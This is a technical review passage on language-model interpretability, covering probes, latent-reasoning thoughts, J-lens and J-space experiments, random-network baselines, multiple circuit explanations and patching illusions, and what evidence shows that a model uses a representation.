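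The table shows results for BERT's last layer, in percent. BERT could see the words it had to predict, which is why it normally got 94 percent of them right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 59 | 94 | 94 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92 | 32 | 62 | 90 |
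| Grammatical relation | 76 | 11 | 7 | 12 |

A probe could read the first two properties well, but only the second mattered to BERT's last step. Without that second property, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

The last column shows the effect of removing random directions, because removing anything might do damage. The third row is hard to interpret because removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, so removing random directions was almost as destructive.

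The first row also doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, accuracy fell most for the middle layers, although the drop for phrase starts was small. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers without erasing them afterwards, in which case a probe on the last layer would find information that the model no longer uses.

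### Patterns that look like reasoning

A readable pattern is especially tempting to believe when it looks like a sequence of reasoning steps. *Latent reasoning models* are useful for testing such patterns because they do their intermediate work without writing it down. A model that reasons in text chooses a word and then reads that word as its next input. Coconut and CODI, two latent reasoning designs, instead feed the model's last activation back in as its next input, several times, before the model answers. Researchers call each of these activations a *latent thought*. Coconut learns to do this in stages that replace written steps with latent thoughts, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into them.

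In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) re-examined two patterns that earlier researchers had found in such models. They trained versions of both designs from GPT-2 small, each with up to six latent thoughts.

Hao and colleagues had found the first pattern in Coconut, on a task that requires following links from a starting concept to the right target. They interrupted the model after each thought and measured the probability it assigned to the concepts it could reach next. The probability seemed to spread over several candidates and then concentrate on the ones that led to the target. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all options one step away before those two steps away. Shen and colleagues had found the second pattern in CODI, on arithmetic problems. They applied the logit lens to its thoughts and found correct intermediate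 results, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

Aswal and colleagues compared these models with controls. One control went through the same training stages as Coconut but used learned filler tokens instead of feeding activations back, so it lacked the loop that supposedly carries out the search. It still showed the same search pattern. Another version kept the loop but had its training stages mixed up, and its pattern ran in the opposite direction. Most of the probability was also on concepts that led to the target, so there was little evidence that the model compared competing candidates.

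The evidence for a scratchpad was no stronger. Overall, the thoughts of the control without a loop matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. In every model, the order of the thoughts also matched the order of the steps much less closely after the first few steps.

These comparisons undermine the explanation for the patterns, but they don't show whether the thoughts affect the answer. To test that, Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts altogether. These are the percentages of correct answers:

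| Model | Links, with thoughts | Links, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without a loop | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Without its continuous thoughts, Coconut did almost as well on the task where they had looked like a search, but it got most of its arithmetic answers wrong.

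The model in the last row did better at arithmetic without its thoughts. The thoughts still strongly influenced its answers, apparently often for the worse. Aswal and colleagues tested their influence by running each model on a different problem and copying in the thoughts from the original one. On arithmetic, this restored the original output more effectively than copying in any other part of the original input, both in this model and in Coconut and CODI. On the linking task, copying in the thoughts restored nothing in any model.

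Aswal and colleagues conclude that use is a matter of degree, partly because amplifying certain directions in Coconut's thoughts changed its answers more often than amplifying random directions, even on the linking task. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results because they amplified the directions by up to 100 times, and a model can respond to an extreme value without depending on the ordinary one. They acknowledge that interventions can push a model outside its normal range.

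Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a somewhat larger model. The search pattern again appeared without the loop. CODI's scratchpad pattern, in which intermediate results alternate with other tokens, disappeared, yet removing CODI's thoughts still lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 44.6 to 23.5 percent. The presence or absence of a pattern therefore doesn't reliably show how much the thoughts matter. They recommend finding out where the thoughts influence behaviour before trying to interpret them. Their models were small and each was trained for a single task, so larger latent reasoning models might have more meaningful patterns.

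In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) interpret such patterns much more favourably. They studied Huginn-3.5B, which passes its activations through the same block of layers 32 times before it answers. For each problem, they started the model from 100 random states. The runs that led to correct answers tended to converge on similar paths, while the others were more scattered. A classifier given the sequence of activations predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC close to 1.0 on school mathematics and about 0.8 on programming. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model thinks differently when it gets a problem right.

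The two studies cover different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Huginn produces its answer from the last activation in the sequence, so these activations must matter, but the patterns that the classifier detects may either help produce correct answers or only accompany them. For example, the activations might settle quickly whenever a problem is easy. Du and colleagues also found similar signals in ordinary language models by treating the activations at successive layers as a chain of thoughts. They present this as a sign that their method is general. By the standard of Aswal and colleagues, the same result would count as a control, and it suggests that the signals aren't specific to latent reasoning.

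Du and colleagues also raised accuracy by favouring runs that the classifier rated highly. This works as long as the classifier's ratings predict correctness, whether or not the model uses the information the classifier reads.

### A small part with most of the effect

An activation can also contain a lot of information about a concept when only a small part of that information drives the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments on this. It defines the *J-space* as everything that a small number of J-lens word vectors can express. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match that can be made by adding positive amounts of a limited number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

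Gurnee and colleagues first split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder. To get each concept vector, they recorded the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space part, made from 16 word vectors, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance.

The researchers then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they tried to swap its choice for another item, using either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the other part. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials with the J-space part and 5 percent with the other part, which held about 93 percent of the variance.

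This comparison favours the J-space in two ways. J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make the model more likely to say a word, so we should expect them to affect what it says. The researchers also rescaled both parts to the same size. Variance grows with the square of length, so the J-space part, with 6.5 percent of the variance, has only about a quarter of the vector's length. Rescaling made it almost four times larger relative to the rest. The experiment therefore compares the effects of the two parts at equal size, not what each contributes in a normal run.

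Two-hop questions are a better test, because the model uses the intermediate concept without saying it. The researchers built averaged probes for these unspoken concepts without the J-lens, then split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the new concept 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainder.

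That 28 percent is large enough to matter, so the rest of the probe does affect the answer, unlike the unused number in the two-number network. But the effect could be indirect, if later layers use the rest of the probe to write the new concept into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues held the original concept's J-space values fixed during the swap, and the 28 percent fell to 6 percent. Most of the effect therefore seems to pass through the J-space.

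Fixing those values may exaggerate this somewhat. If the original concept is China and the new one is France, the J-space still encodes China throughout the run, and the rest of the activation has to outweigh it. The change to France succeeds 6 percent of the time under these conditions, but it could succeed more often by another route if the J-space did not still encode China.

In an informal comment on the paper, Viswanath reports that the part outside the J-space had causal effects in Llama-70B even when the model denied that anyone had injected a concept. This is a single unreviewed result, but it fits the idea that some content influences a model even though the model cannot report it.

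The splits are encouraging for the J-lens, since the part it reads has a large effect on these tasks. They raise a concern about methods that researchers judge by variance explained, such as SAEs and natural language autoencoders, because a reconstruction of the concept vectors could leave out the J-space part completely and still explain 93 percent of the variance.

### One variable in several tasks

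The swap from Spanish to French, which the first section introduced, shows most clearly that use depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages that never named their own language, followed by different questions or instructions. They then exchanged "Spanish" and "French" in the activations at the positions of the question:

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
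|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages in various languages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on essentially every trial and had almost no effect on the other two. The name of the language was readable about equally often for all six kinds, so no one could have predicted from the lens alone which outputs would change.

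The first four rows also rule out that the swap was too weak to affect the last two. But the researchers changed only the question's activations, not the passage's. A model that continues a Spanish text can presumably get the language directly from the words.

In a second experiment, on the length of lines in a passage, the task determined whether the variable could be read. When the model had to continue the text, it broke its lines at roughly the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties had no effect. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and "S" after the swap. The model must have had information about the width in all three cases, but the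 J-lens did not show it during the continuation.

Suppose researchers show that a direction for "deception" changes a model's answer when someone asks whether it is being deceptive. The same direction may not affect what the model does when nobody asks, so they would have to test it on the behaviour they want to monitor.

### What would settle a claim of use

To show convincingly that a model uses the content, researchers first need to name a task and make a prediction that could fail. Replacing one internal value with another specific value is better evidence than deleting it, because the new value predicts a particular answer. For example, replacing the value for "spider" with the one for "ant" should change the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6, which damage to the model would be unlikely to do. The same replacement should work across many prompts, and an equally large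 change in a random direction should not have the same effect. The inserted value also has to be one that the model could produce itself. If the claim is about a mechanism, as with Coconut's search, researchers also need a comparison model that lacks the mechanism.

Interventions support some J-lens readings but not others. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* describes a Chinese token for "most likely" that appears in the J-lens before a model hedges. Suppressing this token made the model commit to one option. Instead of writing "There are several logical places John could have gone", it stated that he went to the stationery store. But Aswal and colleagues cite the same post for a case where J-lens readings suggested a strategy and interventions on those directions did not support it. Given these mixed results, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* seems about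 right to expect that the J-lens will be useful largely for generating hypotheses.

It is much harder to show that a model does not use something, because an intervention can fail by missing the representation. For example, the J-lens swaps between number words worked poorly, although the model must use the number somehow to answer correctly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of them may not line up with the vectors for the number words.

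Later layers can also rebuild what an experimenter removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Other components can also take over, as in the self-repair experiments. Aswal and colleagues similarly argue that a model that solves a problem without latent thoughts may be using a different circuit from the one it uses when they are present, so its success without them doesn't show that it ignores them when it has them.

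A claim that a model doesn't use some information is therefore more credible if the researchers check that the information is still gone in later layers, and if the same intervention has an effect on a task that does need the information. The Spanish experiment meets the second condition. To meet the first, the researchers would also have to change the language in the activations of the passage and confirm that no probe could recover "Spanish" from any layer the continuation depends on.

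## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

When an intervention changes a model's answer as an explanation predicts, the result supports that explanation, but a different one may predict the same change. Researchers have found that thousands of conflicting explanations fit some small networks perfectly. They have also found that some methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

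### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. A scan measures so many places that some will fit by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They cite studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They also ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe could use these averages to tell positive from negative sentences better than chance.

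Unlike the salmon, a random network does process its input. It gives the word "terrible" the same starting vector every time, and its layers scramble this vector without erasing it. A probe can therefore probably decode sentiment from random BERT, and that finding would be correct. But the same accuracy in a trained model isn't evidence that training taught it to represent sentiment.

As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If $k$ out of $B$ copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

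$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often random computation would do as well. They used 20 copies. The smallest possible value is then 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and a single copy that matched the trained network would raise it to 9.5 percent. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the trained network has to beat all 20.

On 1,000 review sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. Most of the probes' advantage over guessing was available without training BERT. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random copies grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

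### Readable features without learning

The evidence on SAEs comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model read the text that activated each feature and wrote a label for the feature. It then read passages with some words marked and used the label to judge whether those words had activated the feature.

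In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a word got a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores in that control were close to chance.

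This control suggests why the random networks did so well. As long as each word keeps its own vector, the words remain distinguishable in a random network, and an SAE can find a feature for "small" or "tasks". One feature from a randomised Pythia-6.9B responded to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". A label that named the word would predict this feature's activations well, although the feature does not distinguish between the word's two meanings.

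The features did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different words, which Heap and colleagues also measured. In the trained models, features covered more words in later layers, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Trained Pythia-6.9B also had features that covered many words and still matched their labels, which the random versions lacked. The study shows that a good average label score isn't enough to distinguish a learned concept from a record of the input. As Heap and colleagues say, it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

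### Thousands of circuits for one function

Random baselines don't help when a network has clearly learned its task and several explanations of how it does so all fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Most of these networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A small network shows how the accounts multiply. For inputs $a$ and $b$, let it have three neurons: $h_1 = a + b$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. Its output is $0.2 + 0.8h_1 - 1.8h_2 - 0.2h_3$:

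| Inputs equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two accounts of the network fit every row. If we count $h_1$ as "true" when it is at least 1, it means "at least one input is 1", and the network uses $h_2$ to compute "at least one, but not both". If we count $h_1$ as true only at 2, it means "both inputs are 1", and the network rules out that case and uses $h_3$ to rule out "neither".

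In a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the researchers found 85 *circuits*, subsets of the neurons and connections that gave the right answers on their own. They could assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two proposed algorithms and searched the network for places where interchange interventions confirmed them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

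Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of accounts from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the search based on interventions. Every network had more than one circuit account. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of accounts, up to about four functions. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

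These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The study counts the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with a backup contains both copies. With two binary inputs there are also only four cases to test, so an explanation can easily pass. The researchers allowed only logic gates as labels, which rules out the most natural description of $h_1$, as the number of inputs that are 1. Still, the researchers ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why, and nobody seems to have done that yet.

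### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough map

Interchange interventions need a map from activations to variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be that simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

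- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

For example, suppose a network keeps $x$, $y$ and $z$ separate and adds them only at the end, but someone claims that it first computes $y + z$. With the base 1 + 2 + 5 and the source 4 + 3 + 6, the claim predicts that replacing the base's $y + z$ with the source's will give 1 + 9 = 10. Each input produces a different activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. It can arrange the activations so that swapping the supposed "$y + z$" part always produces an activation whose output matches the prediction. The map then carries out the claimed algorithm, and the network only has to turn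 the final activation into an answer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues tested this separately, using reversible neural networks as maps. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible map, IIA on held-out examples reached 100 percent in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

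(Méloux and colleagues describe this as a proof that causal abstraction can explain random networks. But the theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the result on random networks is an experimental finding.)

Restricting the map to rotations prevents the lookup trick, but it also assumes that the network stores each variable along a direction, or in a flat space spanned by several. A network might instead encode "the two objects match" only in whether two numbers have the same sign. No single direction carries this information, so a rotation that isolates one direction would miss it, while a flexible map would find it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a linear map may miss real variables, an unrestricted one can confirm false ones, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Researchers working on probes faced the same trade-off years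 earlier and never settled it, though they proposed several solutions, including control tasks.

The experiments make the dilemma look less severe than the theorem does. In the equality task that Geiger and colleagues used to test DAS, the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object still scored about 50 percent with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small, but the result means that the flexible maps people train in practice don't confirm every hypothesis.

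The complexity of the map was also informative. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. So we learn considerably more about the network from finding a simple map that didn't exist before training than from finding that some map exists.

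### Directions that work only when patched

Even a linear map can mislead, because patching a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't use that direction in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues describe how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023).

For example, a component of a model could produce the activation $(d, m)$. $d$ is 1 when the prompt is about France and −1 when it is about Germany, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. $m$ would affect the answer, but it is 0 on every real prompt. The model gets the country from a separate variable $c$, which is also 1 for France and −1 for Germany, and its score for "Paris" exceeds its score for "Berlin" by $c + 2m$.

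Now copy different parts of the activation from a France run into a Germany run:

| What the patch copies | Activation afterwards | Lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| $d$ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| $m$ | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch works because it turns a difference in $d$ into a change in $m$. The France run is 1.41 higher than the Germany run along the diagonal. Adding 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) raises both numbers by 1, which sets $m$ to a value it never has on a real prompt. DAS would pick this direction because it searches for whatever direction changes the answer as predicted.

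The illusion generally arises from combining the same two kinds of direction, one that tracks the concept but has no effect and a dormant one that has an effect but normally doesn't vary. In high-dimensional spaces, the illusion can also occur in larger subspaces, because one can add directions that hardly vary with the concept.

The developers of DAS, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated DAS. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they also argued that the explanations DAS finds still let people predict and control the model.

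Part of this dispute is about what the explanation is for. In the example, someone who wants to make the model output "Paris" can do so with the diagonal direction, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model normally retrieves the country from this component.

The example also suggests two simple checks. The first is whether the patched activation resembles anything the model produces, which (0, 1) doesn't. The second is to patch the whole component. If patching part of it changes the answer but patching all of it doesn't, that's suspicious but not conclusive, because the rest of the component may carry something else that cancels the effect.

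### What can be recovered, and from what data

In all of these cases, the evidence leaves several explanations standing. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence could in principle determine it uniquely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state what they are trying to identify and which alternatives their evidence can't rule out. They sort claims using a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example:

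| Step | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable at this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model wrongly complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this run |

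Evidence from one step doesn't establish claims on a higher one. An earlier layer might represent another concept that influences both these activations and the refusal. A probe would then predict refusals perfectly even if changing the activations it reads had no effect. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers often report evidence from a low step in the language of a higher one. For example, if a label predicts when an SAE feature activates, that is evidence of association, but people read the label as the name of the concept the feature represents.

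Some researchers consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. Anyone can rerun a prompt with a changed activation and see what happens, but it is harder to test a claim about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". To test that claim, one has to know which change to the activation corresponds to recognising harm and to nothing else.

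*Causal representation learning* studies when data can reveal such concepts. It assumes that some underlying variables produced the observations through an unknown process, and asks what would be needed to work backwards to the variables. Without further assumptions or data, this is impossible. Suppose an activation is made up of sentiment and topic:

$$h = \text{sentiment} \cdot (2, 1) + \text{topic} \cdot (1, 3)$$

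Someone who sees only a collection of activations could describe them equally well with other variables, such as "sentiment plus topic" and "sentiment minus topic". Pairs of texts that differ in only one of the original variables narrow the choice. Suppose raising sentiment by 1 changes the activation by (2, 1), and raising topic by 1 changes it by (1, 3). The differences between paired activations then reveal both directions, but not the scale of each variable or which variable is which. If sentiment and topic always change together by equal amounts, every difference is a multiple of (3, 4), and more such data won't separate them.

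Joshi and others developed sparse shift autoencoders, an SAE variant that relies on such pairs. Under the method's assumptions, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary in the data, up to order and scale. The guarantee holds only if the pairs vary in the right ways, which can be hard to ensure for a concept like deception. It also covers only what the activations encode, not what the model uses.

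### Telling two accounts apart

Random baselines are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and leaving them out is hard to justify. But they only rule out explanations that don't depend on training, and Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar". All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network could pass it, since they describe a network that works.

Testing on held-out data helps detect whether a method has memorised its examples. Whether it also helps detect a map that fits only because it is flexible depends on how much the held-out data differ from the training data. The perfect scores on random Pythia models came from held-out sentences with the same structure as the training sentences. A harder test would change the structure, for example by adding a third person, and check whether the same map still works. Researchers have to state beforehand what should happen to the proposed variable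 in the new case.

Agreement between methods is convincing only if the methods could have disagreed. A probe and an SAE can both find "sentiment" in a random network because both pick up the words of the input. DAS and linear probes share the assumption that variables are directions, so they can miss the same things. The evidence that Opus 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49 is better in this respect, because the interventions that confirmed the order shown by the J-lens didn't use the lens.

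Preferring the simplest account is another option, but sparsity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR study, and the researchers ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity seems more useful for choosing maps than algorithms, because the required complexity fell as Pythia learned its task.

A dispute between two specific accounts is easier to settle than the general problem, because researchers can look for an experiment where the accounts predict different results. The two readings of $h_1$ in the small XOR network both fit every input, but they disagree about an intervention. Suppose researchers run the network with one input equal to 1 and set $h_1$ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If $h_1$ means "at least one", its meaning hasn't changed and the output should still be 1. If it means "both", the output should drop to 0.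 The actual output is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. If any output above 0.5 counts as 1, this result contradicts the "both" reading.

A more precise measurement can separate accounts that this one can't. Under the "at least one" reading, the output should stay at 1, but it rises to 1.8. That rise exactly matches an account in which $h_1$ counts the inputs and each one adds 0.8 to the output. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

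Sometimes no available experiment can distinguish between two explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Researchers can still claim whatever the explanations have in common. If two proposed circuits pass every test and both include a neuron that stores the carried 1, the evidence supports the claim that this neuron stores it, even though it doesn't show which account of the rest of the circuit is correct.

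## How much of the computation lies outside the readings?

An account of a network can be right about every variable it covers and still leave out most of what the network computes. It is hard to measure how much is missing, as the J-space shows. The J-space is the part of an activation that a small number of J-lens word directions can express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. Yet when researchers removed the J-space's strongest contents, the model's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

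Variance measures how much the numbers in an activation vary, whether or not anything depends on them. Take the two-number network from the first section, whose output is just $a$. Suppose $a$ has a variance of 1 and $b$ a variance of 15. A readout that recovers only $b$ explains 94 percent of the variance and none of the output, while one that recovers only $a$ explains 6 percent of the variance and predicts every output. So a method that explains most of the variance may miss what determines the output, and the 10 percent figure for the J-lens doesn't mean that it misses nine tenths of the computation.

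A small share can matter this much partly because later layers amplify it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In the middle of the network, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to roughly ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that individual neurons write to produced outputs of about the same size as random ones. (In a real activation, the amplification also depends on what else is there.)

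### How much the J-space can hold

To measure the J-space's capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from more and more J-lens vectors, until an extra vector improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. They typically reached this point at about 25 vectors between 38 and 92 percent of the network's depth, and almost immediately in the first third of the network.

Dehaene and Naccache note that most estimates of human working memory are only three or four items. They suspect that 25 is too high as a count of ideas, because several words can describe one object or scene. A test with lists of 80 words supports them. At each comma, the researchers counted how many of the listed words were among the J-lens's top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had read were present, and only one or two at any single layer. When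 all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The model was presumably representing "animals", which the lens can only express as many animal names. When the list switched to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

One task can also keep another from appearing in the lens. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. At tokens where one of these two tasks appeared in the lens, the other appeared only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent if they had been independent. A reader looking at a single token would therefore usually see at most one of them.

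Most of the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lie outside the J-space. At most about 15 percent of the features in Anthropic's SAE lined up with a few J-lens vectors, not counting features that only trigger the next word. The rest included a feature for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Removing the J-space suggests that not everything outside it is bookkeeping of this kind.

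### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers and set the activation's component along each to zero. They left in place the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the experiment would test its reasoning rather than its ability to say the answer. About 25 vectors are typically active and the experiment removed at most ten, so whatever the model could still do may have relied on the rest. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), therefore overstates the removal when it describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely".

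The researchers tested fourteen tasks. Five were essentially unaffected, even when they removed the vectors from the widest band of layers:

- multiple-choice knowledge questions
- judging the sentiment of a text
- extracting an answer from a passage
- picking the odd one out
- judging whether a sentence is acceptable English

Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller, intact model, on seven other tasks. These were two-hop questions, trivia questions without answer choices, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

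In the last two tasks, the model solved the same school mathematics problems, once writing out its steps and once answering directly. Accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model that answers directly has to keep 21 in its activations until a later layer doubles it, whereas a model that has written "21" can read it from the text.

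On ordinary text, removing the vectors usually left the model's prediction of the next word unchanged. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the vectors, the model wrote something fluent but generic.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the difference as one between automatic and flexible processing, but the results fit this only roughly. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space, yet accuracy on the trivia questions collapsed without it. Multiple-choice questions also test knowledge, but they include the right answer among the options, so the model might need the J-space more for producing an answer than for recognising one. The researchers admit that it isn't always obvious which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that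 one could define a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. But then the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition, and the experiment couldn't count as evidence for it.

### Computation that the lens doesn't show

Near-zero accuracy on two-hop questions shows that the J-space is necessary for them, but not that the computation happens there. Gurnee and colleagues examined where the computation happens for the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with an attribution graph made of J-lens vectors instead of learned features. They split each activation into a few of these vectors and a remainder, then traced how much each part contributed to later layers and to the answer.

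The graph has named nodes for 21, 42 and 49. It also has one for "doubled", which suggests that the model merges "multiply" and "2" into one operation. But neither the 2 nor the final 7 has a node, and the node for 21 gets some input from "seventeen" and none from the 4. Most of the influence on the answer passes through the remainders. This fits Nanda's description of the J-lens as a method for finding variables, not the algorithms that compute them. The graph shows that the model reaches 21 before 42, but not how it adds 4 and 17.

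In other cases, even the variable is missing from the readings. In the line-length experiment, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right width while the J-lens showed no numbers. Across eleven passages, numbers appeared at the most positions when the model had to give only the first letter of the line length. The model never wrote a number in that case, so the count enters the J-space when a further step requires it, even if the model is not about to say it.

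Grammar works in a similar way. When the researchers asked the model to predict the next word of a passage, it chose the adjective "unacceptable", and the word "adjective" did not appear in the readings. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

The activations contain information about such properties even when no one asks about them. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for properties like tense by averaging activations, then removed the J-space part of each probe. Past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. When they told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the lens's list but the probe's output barely changed.

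### What failed swaps can mean

Another way to test coverage is to see whether one reading accounts for all the uses of a concept. In Gurnee and colleagues' *broadcast test*, which replaced one concept with another (such as "France" with "China") across several questions, the model gave the new concept's answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At the original strength, the replacement succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, but in only 34 of 144 for the other three categories (months, animals and number words).

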